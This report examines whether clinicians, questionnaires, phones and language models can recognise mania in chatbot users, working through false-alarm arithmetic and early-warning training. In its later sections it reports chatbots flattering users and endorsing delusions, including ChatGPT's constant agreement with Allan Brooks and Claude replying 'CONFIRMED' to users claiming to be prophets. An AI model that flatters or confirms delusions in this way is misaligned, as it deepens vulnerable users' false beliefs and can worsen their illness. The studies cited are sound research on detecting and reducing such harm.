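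| Randomized trial | Sleep and mood in people given their usual chatbot or a calmer one | Most rival explanations, if the trial is large enough | Few participants will become manic |

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford are planning to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. If patients' sleep and spending had usually changed before their chatbot use increased, chatbots would seem much less likely to start episodes. The logs might still show that chatbots made those episodes worse.

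A change of model can help test whether chatbots make mania worse, because users don't choose when it happens. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, a very large number of people began to get different replies within a short time, whatever their mood or drug use. Researchers with access to health records could check whether admissions for mania then fell among heavy users but not among people who rarely used ChatGPT. They would need users' consent to link health records to ChatGPT use, and people who are manic may be less likely to give it.

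A randomized trial in the general public would need roughly 120,000 people in each group for a year to detect a doubling of a yearly risk of one in 5,000. Researchers would need far fewer participants if they recruited people with bipolar disorder and measured sleep and mood every day instead of waiting for full episodes. It would be unethical to give these patients a chatbot that the researchers expected to harm them, but half could receive a calmer version of the chatbot they already use.

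AI companies could run a simpler experiment themselves. When OpenAI next releases a less flattering model, it could give a random half of its users access a month early. It already has the time of every message, so it could then compare how many people in each half chat through the night. This would provide little direct evidence about mania, but it would test whether flattery keeps people awake.

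## How well clinicians, questionnaires and phones recognize mania

Clinicians diagnose mania by talking to the patient, watching how they behave and finding out what has changed, because no blood test or brain scan can detect it. Clinicians have far more information than a chatbot does, and they still make many mistakes.

### What a clinician looks for

A psychiatrist wants to know when the change began, what the person was like before, and what they have done since. Patients' accounts can be poor, so the psychiatrist also tries to ask a partner, parent or friend. A husband might report that his wife has cleaned the garage at 3 a.m. three nights running and bought two cars. She may not have mentioned either because neither seemed odd to her.

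Hours of sleep alone don't distinguish mania from insomnia. Someone with insomnia lies awake and feels worn out the next day, while a manic person may sleep three hours and feel rested. The scoring guide in MEASUREcme's *Young Mania Rating Scale (YMRS)* (2011) reflects this difference by giving two of the four possible sleep points for sleeping over an hour less than normal, and three for reporting a decreased need for sleep. A chatbot that asked only how long a user had slept would miss this difference.

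The clinician also observes things that patients are unlikely to think to report, such as whether they can stop talking when someone interrupts. Blood and urine tests can help rule out an overactive thyroid or stimulant drugs as the cause.

### Telling a delusion from faith or ambition

A grandiose belief is not always a delusion. The DSM-5's definition of a delusion excludes beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. A Pentecostal Christian who says God speaks to her in prayer holds a belief that her congregation shares. If she says God has made her the only living prophet and told her to stop eating, her pastor will probably be worried too. A clinician who doesn't know the faith well can ask someone who does.

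Clinicians can rarely recognize mania from the content of a belief alone. They also ask how the belief arose, whether the person can imagine being wrong, and what else changed at the time. A sense of mission that someone with a settled life has had since childhood is less worrying than one that appeared last week, when the person also quit their job. The Young scale gives four of eight points for being "hyper-religious", which makes sense only if it means a change from the person's usual behavior, since a monk who prays for six hours a day may have done so for twenty years.

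Ambition is harder to separate from grandiosity because ambitious people are often overconfident. A founder who expects to build a billion-dollar company can usually say what might go wrong, and will change the plan if nobody buys the product. A founder with a grandiose delusion might take the lack of customers as proof that powerful rivals are suppressing the product. But plenty of healthy founders also explain away bad news, so the difference is partly one of degree.

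Online groups make the cultural test hard to apply. Suppose a user belongs to a forum whose members all believe that their chatbots have become conscious and chosen them. The belief is ordinary within the group, so it may not count as a delusion, even if every member got it from the same flattering product. At the very least, a chatbot's agreement shouldn't count as evidence that other people share the belief.

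### Missed and mistaken diagnoses

Bipolar disorder often goes undiagnosed for years. *Duration of untreated or undiagnosed bipolar disorder and clinical characteristics and outcomes* (Keramatian, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) found that the condition went undiagnosed or untreated for an average of 9.1 years. *Factors influencing delays in the diagnosis and treatment of bipolar disorder* (Levit, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of seven years from the first mood episode to diagnosis. An earlier analysis of 9,415 patients, *Meta-analysis of the interval between the onset and management of bipolar disorder*, put the gap at 5.8 years. The estimates differ partly because researchers count from either the first symptoms or the first full episode, and stop at either diagnosis or treatment.

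Much of this delay occurs because many people become depressed before they ever become manic, so there is no mania yet for a doctor to recognize. In one study that Levit and colleagues reviewed, the median age was 21 at the first depressive episode and 24 at the first manic one. But even when mania or hypomania came first, the median period without treatment was 3.5 years, compared with 11 years when depression came first.

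Doctors most often mistake bipolar disorder for depression. *Identifying prior signals of bipolar disorder using primary care electronic health records* cites a British study in which 10% of 233 people taking antidepressants had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. Among young people whom researchers diagnosed with bipolar disorder after a systematic interview, about a third had previously been diagnosed with depression, and slightly more with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). At a Montreal clinic, the referring doctors' suspicions agreed only weakly with the psychiatrists' diagnoses (0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

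Relatives have the best view of a change, but they can misinterpret it too. Levit and colleagues describe parents who attributed the early symptoms to grief, family conflict or drug use, and caregivers in India who saw the disorder as a supernatural punishment.

Mild episodes are the easiest to miss. In one study, the average time to diagnosis was more than twice as long for people whose first episodes involved no psychosis and did not seem to disrupt their work or social life. A chatbot would probably have the same trouble, since a user in this state may just seem cheerful and busy.

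### The Mood Disorder Questionnaire

Researchers developed screening questionnaires partly to shorten these delays. The best known, the Mood Disorder Questionnaire, has 13 yes-or-no questions about manic symptoms, such as whether the person has ever had much more energy than usual. Two more cover whether several symptoms occurred during the same period and how much trouble they caused. The usual threshold is seven symptoms that occurred together and caused at least moderate problems.

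Because the questions cover a person's whole life, a positive result doesn't mean they are manic now. Someone who had one manic episode ten years ago should still screen positive.

Researchers judge the questionnaire by comparing its results with those of a diagnostic interview. Its sensitivity is the share of people with bipolar disorder whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom it does not flag.

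| People tested | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 198 outpatients, mostly at US clinics for mood disorders | 73% | 90% |
| Patients with mood disorders, 21 studies pooled | 62% | 85% |
| Patients not already known to have bipolar disorder, six studies pooled | 37% | 88% |
| US general population | 28% | 97% |
| Italian general population | 43% | 96% |

The pooled figures come from *The Validity of the Mood Disorder Questionnaire for Screening Bipolar Disorder* (2015). The drop from 62% to 37% suggests that the questionnaire works best for people who already have a diagnosis, and so need screening least. They have probably discussed past episodes with a doctor and learned to describe them as symptoms, while someone without a diagnosis may remember a similar episode as a happy time.

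In the general population, the questionnaire missed more than half of the people with bipolar disorder. The US researchers, who interviewed 695 people by telephone, thought the interview partly explained this, because such interviews give only moderately consistent results when repeated with members of the public. They also found that many people without the disorder say yes to individual questions. About 36% of the population reported periods of unusual irritability, and 31% reported periods of unusual confidence.

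The Italian result comes from Cantone, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *The Inaccuracy of the Mood Disorder Questionnaire for Bipolar Disorder*. They analyzed 2,337 people, of whom about seven (0.3%) had bipolar disorder. The questionnaire identified three of them, a sensitivity of 43%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 11% to 80%.

The false alarms matter more for a chatbot company. With a specificity of 96%, the questionnaire wrongly flagged about 88 of the more than 2,300 people who were healthy or had other illnesses. It flagged 91 people in total and found three true cases, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, was 3.3%. This is easy to confuse with specificity, as in the paper's abstract, which states that people who screen positive "are unlikely to be false positives" when about 97% of them were.

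The same questionnaire performs much better in clinics, mostly because bipolar disorder is more common among the people who take it there. Neurotorium's *Mood Disorder Questionnaire (MDQ)* reports a pooled positive predictive value of 58%. Chatbot users are more like the Italian public than like patients at a mood clinic.

Some of the people wrongly flagged for bipolar disorder were doing well. In *Can adaptive hyperactivation result in a positive score*, Atzeni and Fornaro (2025) examined 91 people who had screened positive in an Italian community survey. A third of them had a high quality of life and about as many psychiatric diagnoses as people who had screened negative. Their high energy seems to have served them well, and Atzeni and Fornaro warn against treating such people as ill. The rest had more anxiety, obsessive-compulsive and eating disorders than the comparison group, so a false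 positive for bipolar disorder may still indicate another disorder.

### Scales for mania happening now

A chatbot would need to recognize a current episode, so two other instruments are more relevant. One is the Altman Self-Rating Mania Scale, which covers the past week. A chatbot could easily ask its five questions, which are about elevated mood, self-confidence, need for sleep, talkativeness and activity. Each is scored from 0 to 4, and a total of 6 or more suggests that the person may be manic or hypomanic.

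How well the scale works is less clear. An early validation study found a sensitivity of about 86% and a specificity of 87%. *A comparative evaluation of three self-rating scales for acute mania* (2001) tested the scale on 44 patients with bipolar disorder shortly after they entered hospital in a manic or mixed state, and on 31 of them again after several weeks of treatment. The scale's sensitivity was 93% but its specificity was only 33%, so it wrongly flagged two thirds of those without acute symptoms. The other two scales in the study wrongly flagged fewer people but missed more cases.

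The high sensitivity is encouraging because researchers have often assumed that manic patients can't report their own symptoms. Meyer, Crist and colleagues, in *Are existing self-ratings of acute manic symptoms in adults reliable and valid?*, say that this assumption delayed the development of self-rating scales. A person can lack insight into being ill and still know that they are sleeping four hours a night. However, the hospital patients had just been admitted, so someone had probably told them they were manic. A user alone at home who feels wonderful may be less patient with the questions, or may guess their purpose and deny having symptoms.

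A trained clinician takes 15 to 30 minutes to score the Young Mania Rating Scale, which has 11 items covering the past 48 hours. Four items (irritability, speech, content of thought, and disruptive behavior) count double to compensate for poor cooperation from severely ill patients. The maximum score is 60. According to *Resilience and Attachment in Patients with Major Depressive Disorder and Bipolar Disorder*, a score of at least 13 indicates possible mania or hypomania, a score of at least 21 indicates probable mania or hypomania, and the clinician's observations matter more than the patient's reports.

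A text chatbot could not make most of those observations. Speech, disruptive behavior, appearance and physical activity account for 24 of the 60 points, and clinicians give the higher scores on these items mainly for what they see and hear.

What remains would flag many healthy people. A founder in the week of a product launch might be cheerful and self-confident (2 points), feel more energetic (1), sleep two hours less than usual (2), feel talkative (2), have quick thoughts (1) and be absorbed in a special project (4). The total is 12, one point below the lower threshold. A clinician who met the founder would probably score some of these items lower, because it is normal to be cheerful during a successful launch.

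The Young scale measures how severe mania is in people a clinician already believes are manic. It is not meant for diagnosis, and its insight item shows why. The item gives the worst score to a patient who "denies any behavior change", which a healthy person could also do truthfully.

Even a very accurate test would not be good enough to screen the public for mania. *Efficacy of spironolactone as adjunctive therapy to sodium valproate in bipolar‐I disorder* cites an Iranian study in which the Young scale had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 96%. If clinicians could apply it with that accuracy to a million people, about 1,100 of them manic, they would correctly flag about 1,000 and wrongly flag about 40,000, so only one flag in 40 would be right. At a clinic where half of the patients were manic, 96% of the flags would be right. Psychiatrists are right much more often than one time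 in 40 because somebody is usually already worried about the people they see.

### Signs that come before an episode

Full mania often follows a period of milder changes. *Toward clinical digital phenotyping* (Huckvale, Venkatesh and Christensen, 2019) reports that subtle symptoms commonly appear up to four weeks before a relapse of bipolar disorder. Disturbed sleep is the early sign of mania that patients report most often. Other signs include increased energy, talking and spending, new plans, and irritability.

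Plans and spending are the signs most likely to appear in text, because people ask chatbots for help with them. Lost sleep, the most common sign, is much harder to see. If a person uses a chatbot once a week, it would have about four conversations in which to detect any of these changes.

Mild signs of mania are weak evidence in a stranger. On the Young scale, the mildest abnormal content of thought is "questionable plans, new interests", which also describes many people who aren't manic. Such signs mean more in someone whose history is known. Depp, Torous and Thompson (2016), in *Technology-Based Early Warning Systems for Bipolar Disorder*, explain that the same warning signs may recur across a person's episodes, a pattern clinicians call a relapse signature. One patient might email old school friends before every episode, and another might repaint the house.

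Patients usually identify their relapse signature, the early warning signs particular to them, by looking back. Because they already know when they had episodes, they may remember a new hobby that preceded one and forget five new hobbies that no episode followed.

### What phones can detect

Phones could help with this problem by recording behavior as it happens. The kind of system Depp and colleagues describe would collect data such as sleep, movement, voice and number of calls, along with the patient's own mood ratings. A statistical model would identify which changes came before past episodes. When similar changes passed a set threshold, the system would send a warning, ideally with advice on what to do.

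Each kind of data has shown some promise. Researchers have used activity trackers to distinguish people with bipolar disorder from healthy people and from people with depression. Tone of voice and location have correlated with clinicians' ratings of mood, and researchers combining several sensors have accurately identified when patients they were monitoring were in an episode. Huckvale and colleagues list voice as a source of signs that mania is returning, but list typing patterns for depression. That would give a chatbot with a voice mode an advantage in detecting mania over one that handles only text.

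The evidence is better for depression than for mania. Patients' ratings of their own depression on mobile devices generally match what clinicians find, but their ratings of mania match less consistently. Phones also tend to overestimate how long people sleep and to miss disturbed nights, compared with dedicated activity monitors, which is a serious weakness when detecting mania.

The studies were also small and short. Huckvale and colleagues say that typical datasets cover a few tens of people for a short time, and Depp and colleagues say that many tools were tested over three months. About 70% of people with bipolar disorder relapse or deteriorate within five years of a manic episode. If that risk were spread evenly, about 6% would relapse or deteriorate in any three months. A study of 30 patients would then include roughly two relapses, either of which could be depressive. That is too few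 to measure how well a system predicts mania. The reviews date from 2016 and 2019, and newer systems may do better, but their studies will also include too few episodes unless they are much larger or longer.

Many participants stop using the devices or provide data less often than planned. In one pilot study that used activity trackers to predict relapse, the researchers blamed the disappointing accuracy partly on missing data. Someone becoming manic might also stop wearing a tracker just when its data is most needed.

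Most of this research concerns patients who already have a diagnosis. Detecting mania in a known patient is easier than finding manic people among millions of strangers, because the illness has already been identified and the patient's behavior when well can serve as a baseline.

A personal baseline can make a change in behavior much easier to detect. Suppose chatbot users send an average of 10 messages a week between midnight and 5 a.m., with a standard deviation of 30 because a few people send hundreds. One woman normally sends 5, with a standard deviation of 2, and this week she sends 25. A system that compared her with other users would miss the change, because 25 is only half a standard deviation above their average, but it is ten standard deviations above her own.

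These numbers are invented. The best measured example in Depp and colleagues' review concerns suicidal thoughts, not mania. A model that tracked changes in people's negative moods predicted suicidal thoughts two to three weeks later with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 95%. It did better than predictions based on how suicidal people were at the start.

A personal baseline corrects for lasting habits but not for temporary causes of late-night messaging. The woman may have a new baby, a deadline or a friend in another time zone, and the system would have to ask her. The system also needs a record of her when she was well. If she opened her account in the first week of a manic episode, it would treat 25 late-night messages a week as normal for her and might detect a change only when she recovered.

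## Can a language model recognize mania from conversation?

Unlike a phone's sensors or a questionnaire, a language model can use everything a person says. Recent models identify manic symptoms well in psychiatric interviews, where the interviewer has already asked about relevant symptoms. There is much less evidence that they can do so in ordinary chats. So few users are manic in any given week that even a very accurate model could raise more false alarms than correct ones.

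### Models reading psychiatric interviews

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with 108 clinicians from three German hospitals. The clinicians watched videos of interviews with three simulated patients, one each with mania, depression and schizophrenia, while the models read only the transcripts. Both groups rated 100 symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess, and three experts agreed on the correct ratings.

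On the mania interview, GPT-5.1 rated 76% of the symptoms correctly, compared with 68% for the average clinician. It did better than about 93% of the clinicians, but most of them were early in their careers, and the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Clinicians often erred by rating a symptom as present or absent when the interview gave too little evidence, whereas GPT-5.1 more often erred by declining to judge. It declined 63% of the time on symptoms that an interviewer has to see, such as restlessness. A chatbot would need this kind of caution because much of mania doesn't show in text.

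This is good evidence that a model can recognize manic symptoms from words alone. But a psychiatric interview is designed to bring symptoms out. All three patients were also ill, so GPT-5.1 was not tested on healthy people who were cheerful and busy.

Results with real patients have been weaker. In *A pipeline for automatic bipolar disorder analysis through anonymization and LLM-as-a-judge*, Tremopoulos, De Prisco and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, Qwen2-Audio, on 41 recordings of interviews in Spanish and Catalan with people in different phases of bipolar disorder. Its best F1 score, which falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms, was 59% for mania and 46% for periods when patients were well. The second figure matters more for a chatbot because nearly all of its users are well. Qwen2-Audio is far from the strongest model available, so a newer one might do better.

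Yamaguchi, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Classification of Bipolar Disorder Across Mood States*, recorded 61 patients with bipolar disorder and 99 healthy volunteers in Japan. They used a statistical classifier, not a language model, to analyze features of both voice and wording. It distinguished patients from volunteers with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 86%. But it could not reliably distinguish patients with manic or mixed symptoms from patients who were well, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It may have learned lasting traits of people with the disorder, in which case it would flag the same person whether they were well or ill. That comparison included only 15 patients with manic or mixed symptoms, so a larger study might find a difference. At least 96% of the statistically significant features were acoustic, and so are absent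 from typed messages.

*Speech and Language Markers of Bipolar Disorder* (Zaher, Ahrens and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies of speech and concludes that the evidence is not yet good enough for clinical uses such as predicting relapse or detecting a change of state. Most of the studies tried to identify the disorder or the patient's current mood, and few tried to predict an episode.

### What the studies counted as the right answer

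A model's score is hard to interpret unless we know who decided which answers were right. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2025) used clinicians' ratings as the standard. Its models read interviews with 409 people at high risk of schizophrenia and estimated their scores on a general psychiatric scale nearly as consistently as human raters, even though the interviewers had not been following that scale.

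Studies of social media have weaker labels. In *Beyond Architectures*, Hasan and Saquer (2025) trained models to find signs of bipolar disorder in Reddit posts that annotators had labeled without clinical diagnoses. Shimgekar and colleagues trained their classifier of delusional language on posts from forums about delusion-like experiences and from other forums. A model trained this way may learn how people write in forums about illness, where they name medicines and mention appointments, but people write differently to a chatbot during a first episode.

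Other models have been tested on notes by clinicians, who had already done most of the work of recognizing symptoms. In *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, GPT-4.0 did best of three models on Chinese hospital records. All three were less reliable for uncommon diagnoses, and accuracy was lower for adolescents and young adults, the age groups in which bipolar disorder often begins.

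| Study | Material | What counted as the right answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenz and colleagues | Interviews with three simulated patients | Three experts' agreed ratings of each symptom | No healthy person |
| Tremopoulos and colleagues | 41 interviews with patients | The patient's phase of illness | Patients during well periods |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Recorded conversation, picture descriptions and storytelling | Clinical diagnosis and scores on mood scales | Volunteers with no psychiatric history |
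| Chen and colleagues | Interviews with 409 people | Clinicians' symptom ratings | None; everyone was at high risk |
| Hasan and Saquer | Reddit posts | Annotators' labels | Other Reddit posts |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | Reddit posts | Mainly the forum where each post appeared | Posts from other forums |

None of the interview studies was designed to include healthy people who were excited. Some of the Reddit posters were probably healthy and excited, but nobody examined them. A classifier that can distinguish a manic patient from a calm volunteer retelling Cinderella (one of the tasks in the Japanese study) might still mistake a bride excited about her wedding for a manic patient.

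Large tests of chatbots don't fill this gap. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models in conversations with 200 simulated patients. The cases covered suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse and people at no risk, but not mania. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgment but 79.9 for asking about the risk, on which the worst configuration scored 22. If the same is true of mania, many models will respond sensibly to visible signs but fail to ask the question that would settle what those signs mean.

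*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) had a model play a user in the early stages of mania, with instructions not to "oversell it". But its automated judge evaluated only the chatbot's replies. A chatbot could score well by responding sensibly to every user, so the scores don't show whether it recognized the mania.

### OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%

The best-known figure from ordinary conversations is OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages contain such signs.

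These two percentages also suggest that a detector often has little evidence to work with. The share of messages is a seventh of the share of users, so if the average user sends 25 messages a week, a flagged user averages only three or four flagged messages.

OpenAI said it accepts some false alarms as part of a tradeoff between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), which is especially hard to manage when cases are so rare.

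The same difficulty affects the estimate itself. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users, false alarms would make up 500 of every 700 flags, and the true figure would be close to 0.02%. Even then, the detector's specificity would be 99.95%, far better than any in the studies above. If the detector raised no false alarms but missed half the cases, the true figure would be 0.14%. OpenAI did not publish the detector's error rates. Georgetown Law (2025) criticized the company for not detailing how it had identified the conversations and for not committing to regular updates.

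The survey figures multiplied earlier gave a rough estimate of 1,100 manic people per million, while OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania together was 700 per million. OpenAI may have missed many cases, but it was also looking for emergencies, and many manic people probably use ChatGPT for things like spreadsheet help without writing anything that reveals their state.

### False alarms per million users

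Suppose 700 of every million users are in a manic or psychotic state in a given week, and a classifier detects 90% of them. It will correctly flag 630 people. It will also wrongly flag a small fraction of the other 999,300, and its specificity determines how many.

| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Healthy users flagged at least once in 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
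| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% | 0.5% |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% turns a nearly useless flag into a fairly good one. Even then, a service with 800 million users would wrongly flag about 80,000 people every week.

The last column assumes the weekly checks are independent. A healthy user with a 99.9% chance of passing each week has only about a 95% chance of passing 52 weeks in a row. Real errors would be concentrated in fewer people. A user who writes horror stories, for example, might be flagged every week, while most users never are.

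Published classifiers have a specificity far below 99.99%. Shimgekar and colleagues' classifier found 88% of the delusion-related posts in its test set, and 94% of the posts it flagged were delusion-related. The 94% figure depends on the researchers having collected equal numbers of delusion-related and other posts. The reported scores imply a specificity of roughly 94% to 98%. If the classifier were run once on each of a million users, 700 of whom were delusional, at most about 3% of the users it flagged would be delusional.

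False alarms occur even where psychological harm is common. Moore and colleagues studied chat logs from people who reported such harm. They checked all 133 messages that their automated annotator had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed 82. They recommend using the annotator only for broad statistics or to select messages for human review.

A company could raise the threshold for a flag, but it would then miss more people. If a stricter threshold had 99.99% specificity but detected only 30% of cases, about two thirds of the flags would be correct and the company would miss 490 of the 700 people.

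A stronger model could also review whatever a low-cost classifier flags. If the classifier has a specificity of 99% and the second model clears 99% of the healthy people flagged, about 100 false flags remain per million healthy people. The second model can only clear that many if it doesn't repeat the classifier's mistakes, and both might mistake a convincing first-person novel for real mania.

### People who sound manic

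Fiction is hard to judge because a character can say exactly what a delusional person would say. If a novelist pastes in chapter twelve, narrated by a man who believes he is the last prophet, a chatbot without memory won't see the first eleven. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help their annotator distinguish role-play from sincere statements, and it still made mistakes. A user's statement that it is all fiction isn't conclusive either. One participant in their study began using a chatbot to write stories and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A chatbot might learn more from what the user says outside the story, such as that they have booked a flight to the place where the prophet is to appear.

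In one study in Zaher and colleagues' review, manic patients used a lot of religious language. A classifier that learned this association could flag a minister drafting a sermon. Comparing users with their own past behavior helps with many other false alarms but may fail here. During Ramadan, a Muslim user may sleep less, send messages before dawn and write more about God than in any other month. These changes have an ordinary explanation that the user could give in a sentence.

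Investors want to hear about enormous markets, so startup founders ask chatbots to make their pitches bolder. A classifier run on the whole conversation might then treat the most grandiose lines as a sign of the founder's mood, even though the chatbot may have written them.

Stimulant use can look like mania in conversation. A student who takes amphetamines to finish a dissertation may write at great length through the night and feel brilliant. Under the DSM-5, this isn't a manic episode if the drug explains it, so a classifier that labels it mania is wrong, but the student may still be in danger. By contrast, someone who recently started a prescribed stimulant for ADHD may just be getting more done.

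Writing in a second language can have some of the same features as manic speech. Zaher and colleagues list grammatical errors and repeated words among the signs of mania, and language learners produce both. Chen and colleagues' models did about as well on foreign-language interviews as on the rest. This is encouraging, but a clinical interview with a Korean patient in Korean doesn't test how well a model would assess a Korean engineer chatting in English.

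In most of these cases, the user could easily supply the missing fact, such as that the text is a novel or that the exam is on Friday. The model writing the replies can ask for it, which gives it an advantage over a classifier that only scans messages in the background. This advantage depends on the model asking in a way that doesn't offend the many people who are well.

### When the discovery is real

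A claim to have solved a problem that defeated experts is a much weaker sign of grandiosity than it used to be, now that AI can help non-experts solve some of them. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report, describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals that had gone unread for more than 200 years. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke the cipher in six hours, and Church needed to know "very little" about codebreaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

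If AI tools lead more healthy people to claim breakthroughs, such claims can become a much weaker sign of mania. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1,100 of every million users are manic and 1% of them claim a breakthrough in a given week, which makes 11 people. If one in 100,000 healthy users does the same, that adds 10 people, and about half of the claimants are manic. If AI tools raise the healthy rate to one in 1,000, there are about 1,000 healthy claimants, and only about 1% of all claimants are manic. A chatbot that learned from older text to be suspicious of amateur breakthroughs would then be wrong more often.

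Some healthy claimants will be wrong. Schneier (2026) reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and the first reader to comment linked to an apparent refutation. A false claim isn't good evidence of mania either, because a sycophantic chatbot can persuade a healthy person that they have made a discovery, as may have happened to Allan Brooks.

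A model can avoid much of this guesswork by checking the claim. If someone says they have solved a cipher, the model can apply the proposed key to the entire message and see whether it produces readable text without special exceptions for difficult symbols. It can then compare the names and places in that text with historical records. Church spent several evenings reviewing the result and asked Tomokiyo to verify it, and a chatbot could suggest the same steps to anyone.

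The check has to be a real one, like the one Brooks got from Gemini, which had not spent weeks praising his work as ChatGPT had. A company could do something similar by sending the claim to a fresh copy of the model without the earlier conversation.

Solving a cipher correctly doesn't show that a person is well. Someone could decode a letter from 1809 while awake for a fourth night without feeling tired, and be convinced that the French government must hear about it by morning. Their reduced need for sleep, their urgency and their plans would be better evidence of mania than the discovery. The chatbot can confirm that the solution is right and still ask why the news is so urgent.

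### Flagging the chatbot's replies

A company could avoid much of the difficulty by using classifiers to detect bad replies instead of ill users. Adler tried this on the transcripts of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, using classifiers that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT and released publicly. According to Futurism, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness.

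Adler got this result from the transcript, which contained everything ChatGPT said to Brooks. He did not need to know whether Brooks was manic or how much he had slept. The percentages would be more informative alongside figures for ordinary users, since a chatbot that agrees with nearly everyone would also score high in a conversation about a recipe. Even without that comparison, a long run of such messages about a discovery that would change the world was reason enough for someone at OpenAI to review the conversation.

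Bad replies are probably also much more common than manic users, so a larger share of a classifier's flags would be correct. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's replies contain unjustified praise, and that a classifier detects them with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Roughly half of its flags would be correct. If a classifier with the same accuracy screened a million people for mania, and 700 of them were manic, only about 1% of its flags would be correct. A mistaken flag also does less harm if it leads to a slightly cooler reply than if it leads to a note about someone's mental health.

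Chatbots' replies also seem a little easier to judge than users' messages. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) had a language model label messages from the logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. When it labeled a chatbot's message as endorsing a delusion, human raters agreed 75% of the time, compared with 67% for users' messages. The human raters also agreed with each other slightly more about the chatbots' messages. But this advantage doesn't hold for every kind of reply. Moore and colleagues' automated labels for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities agreed with human raters barely more often than chance.

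Mehta and colleagues found that once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, and its own earlier messages predicted this for longer than the user's messages did. In their statistical model, this tendency roughly tripled the odds, on average, that a chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. These patterns come from a small group and don't prove causation, but they are another reason to focus on replies. They suggest that a company should catch the first bad reply before it influences later ones.

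*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by Anthropic and academic researchers, analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. The larger model found severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality in 0.076% of all the conversations, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. In one group of these, users claimed to be prophets, shamans or God, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED".

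The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a severe case rated as moderate would still count as agreement. The first screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. But the researchers could not have relied on users to report the problem, because in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average.

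Flagging replies still leaves some privacy concerns. A classifier usually needs the user's messages to assess a reply, and a record that one account received forty replies confirming a divine mission reveals a lot about the account's owner. A company could reduce this risk by linking the flags to the model version that wrote the replies, which is what its engineers need to fix, rather than to the user's account.

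Reply classifiers also miss people whose requests are ordinary, such as the sleepless user who wants a resignation letter. The chatbot can write a polite, accurate letter without flattery, so a classifier that detects flattery won't flag the reply.

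## Does acting early change the course of an episode?

Recognizing mania helps a user only if someone can then act on it. The best evidence that early action works comes from people already diagnosed who learned, while well, to notice their own warning signs and ask for treatment. Phone apps that track similar signs have achieved much less.

### Training patients to notice their own signs

In *Randomised controlled trial of efficacy of teaching patients with bipolar disorder*, Perry, Tarrier and colleagues (1999) recruited 69 patients from the British health service who had relapsed in the previous year. They randomly assigned them either to routine care alone or to routine care plus 7 to 12 sessions with a research psychologist, who taught them to recognize the first symptoms of a relapse and seek treatment quickly. The researchers then interviewed everyone every six months for a year and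 a half.

A quarter of the people in routine care had a manic relapse within 17 weeks, compared with 65 weeks in the trained group. Trained patients also had about 30% fewer manic relapses over the 18 months, though with so few people the true figure could be from 8% to 52%. They did better socially and at work too. The training had no effect on depressive relapses, which may mean the benefit didn't come just from time with a psychologist, since that would probably have helped with depression as well.

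*The early warning symptom intervention for patients with bipolar affective disorder* (2004) describes a version of the training with three one-hour sessions. The patient first reconstructs two past manic episodes and marks the point where they lost insight in each. Only signs that appeared before that point in both episodes are useful. The patient then keeps a mood diary for at least a week while well, and crosses off any possible warning sign that also appears in the diary.

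In the second session, the patient writes each remaining sign on a card, writes "insight" on another, and lays the cards out in the order things happened. The patient and clinician choose four to six signs. When any of the earliest two or three appears, the patient should start slowing down and check for the others every day, then call for help if a later one appears. In the third session, they draw up a signed plan that lists whom to call, including one service that is always open, and what treatment the patient should get.

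The training depends on patients acting before they lose insight. They usually have two to four weeks after first noticing a sign, though some have only a few days. Relatives notice about a week later than patients, partly because they can't see what the patient is feeling.

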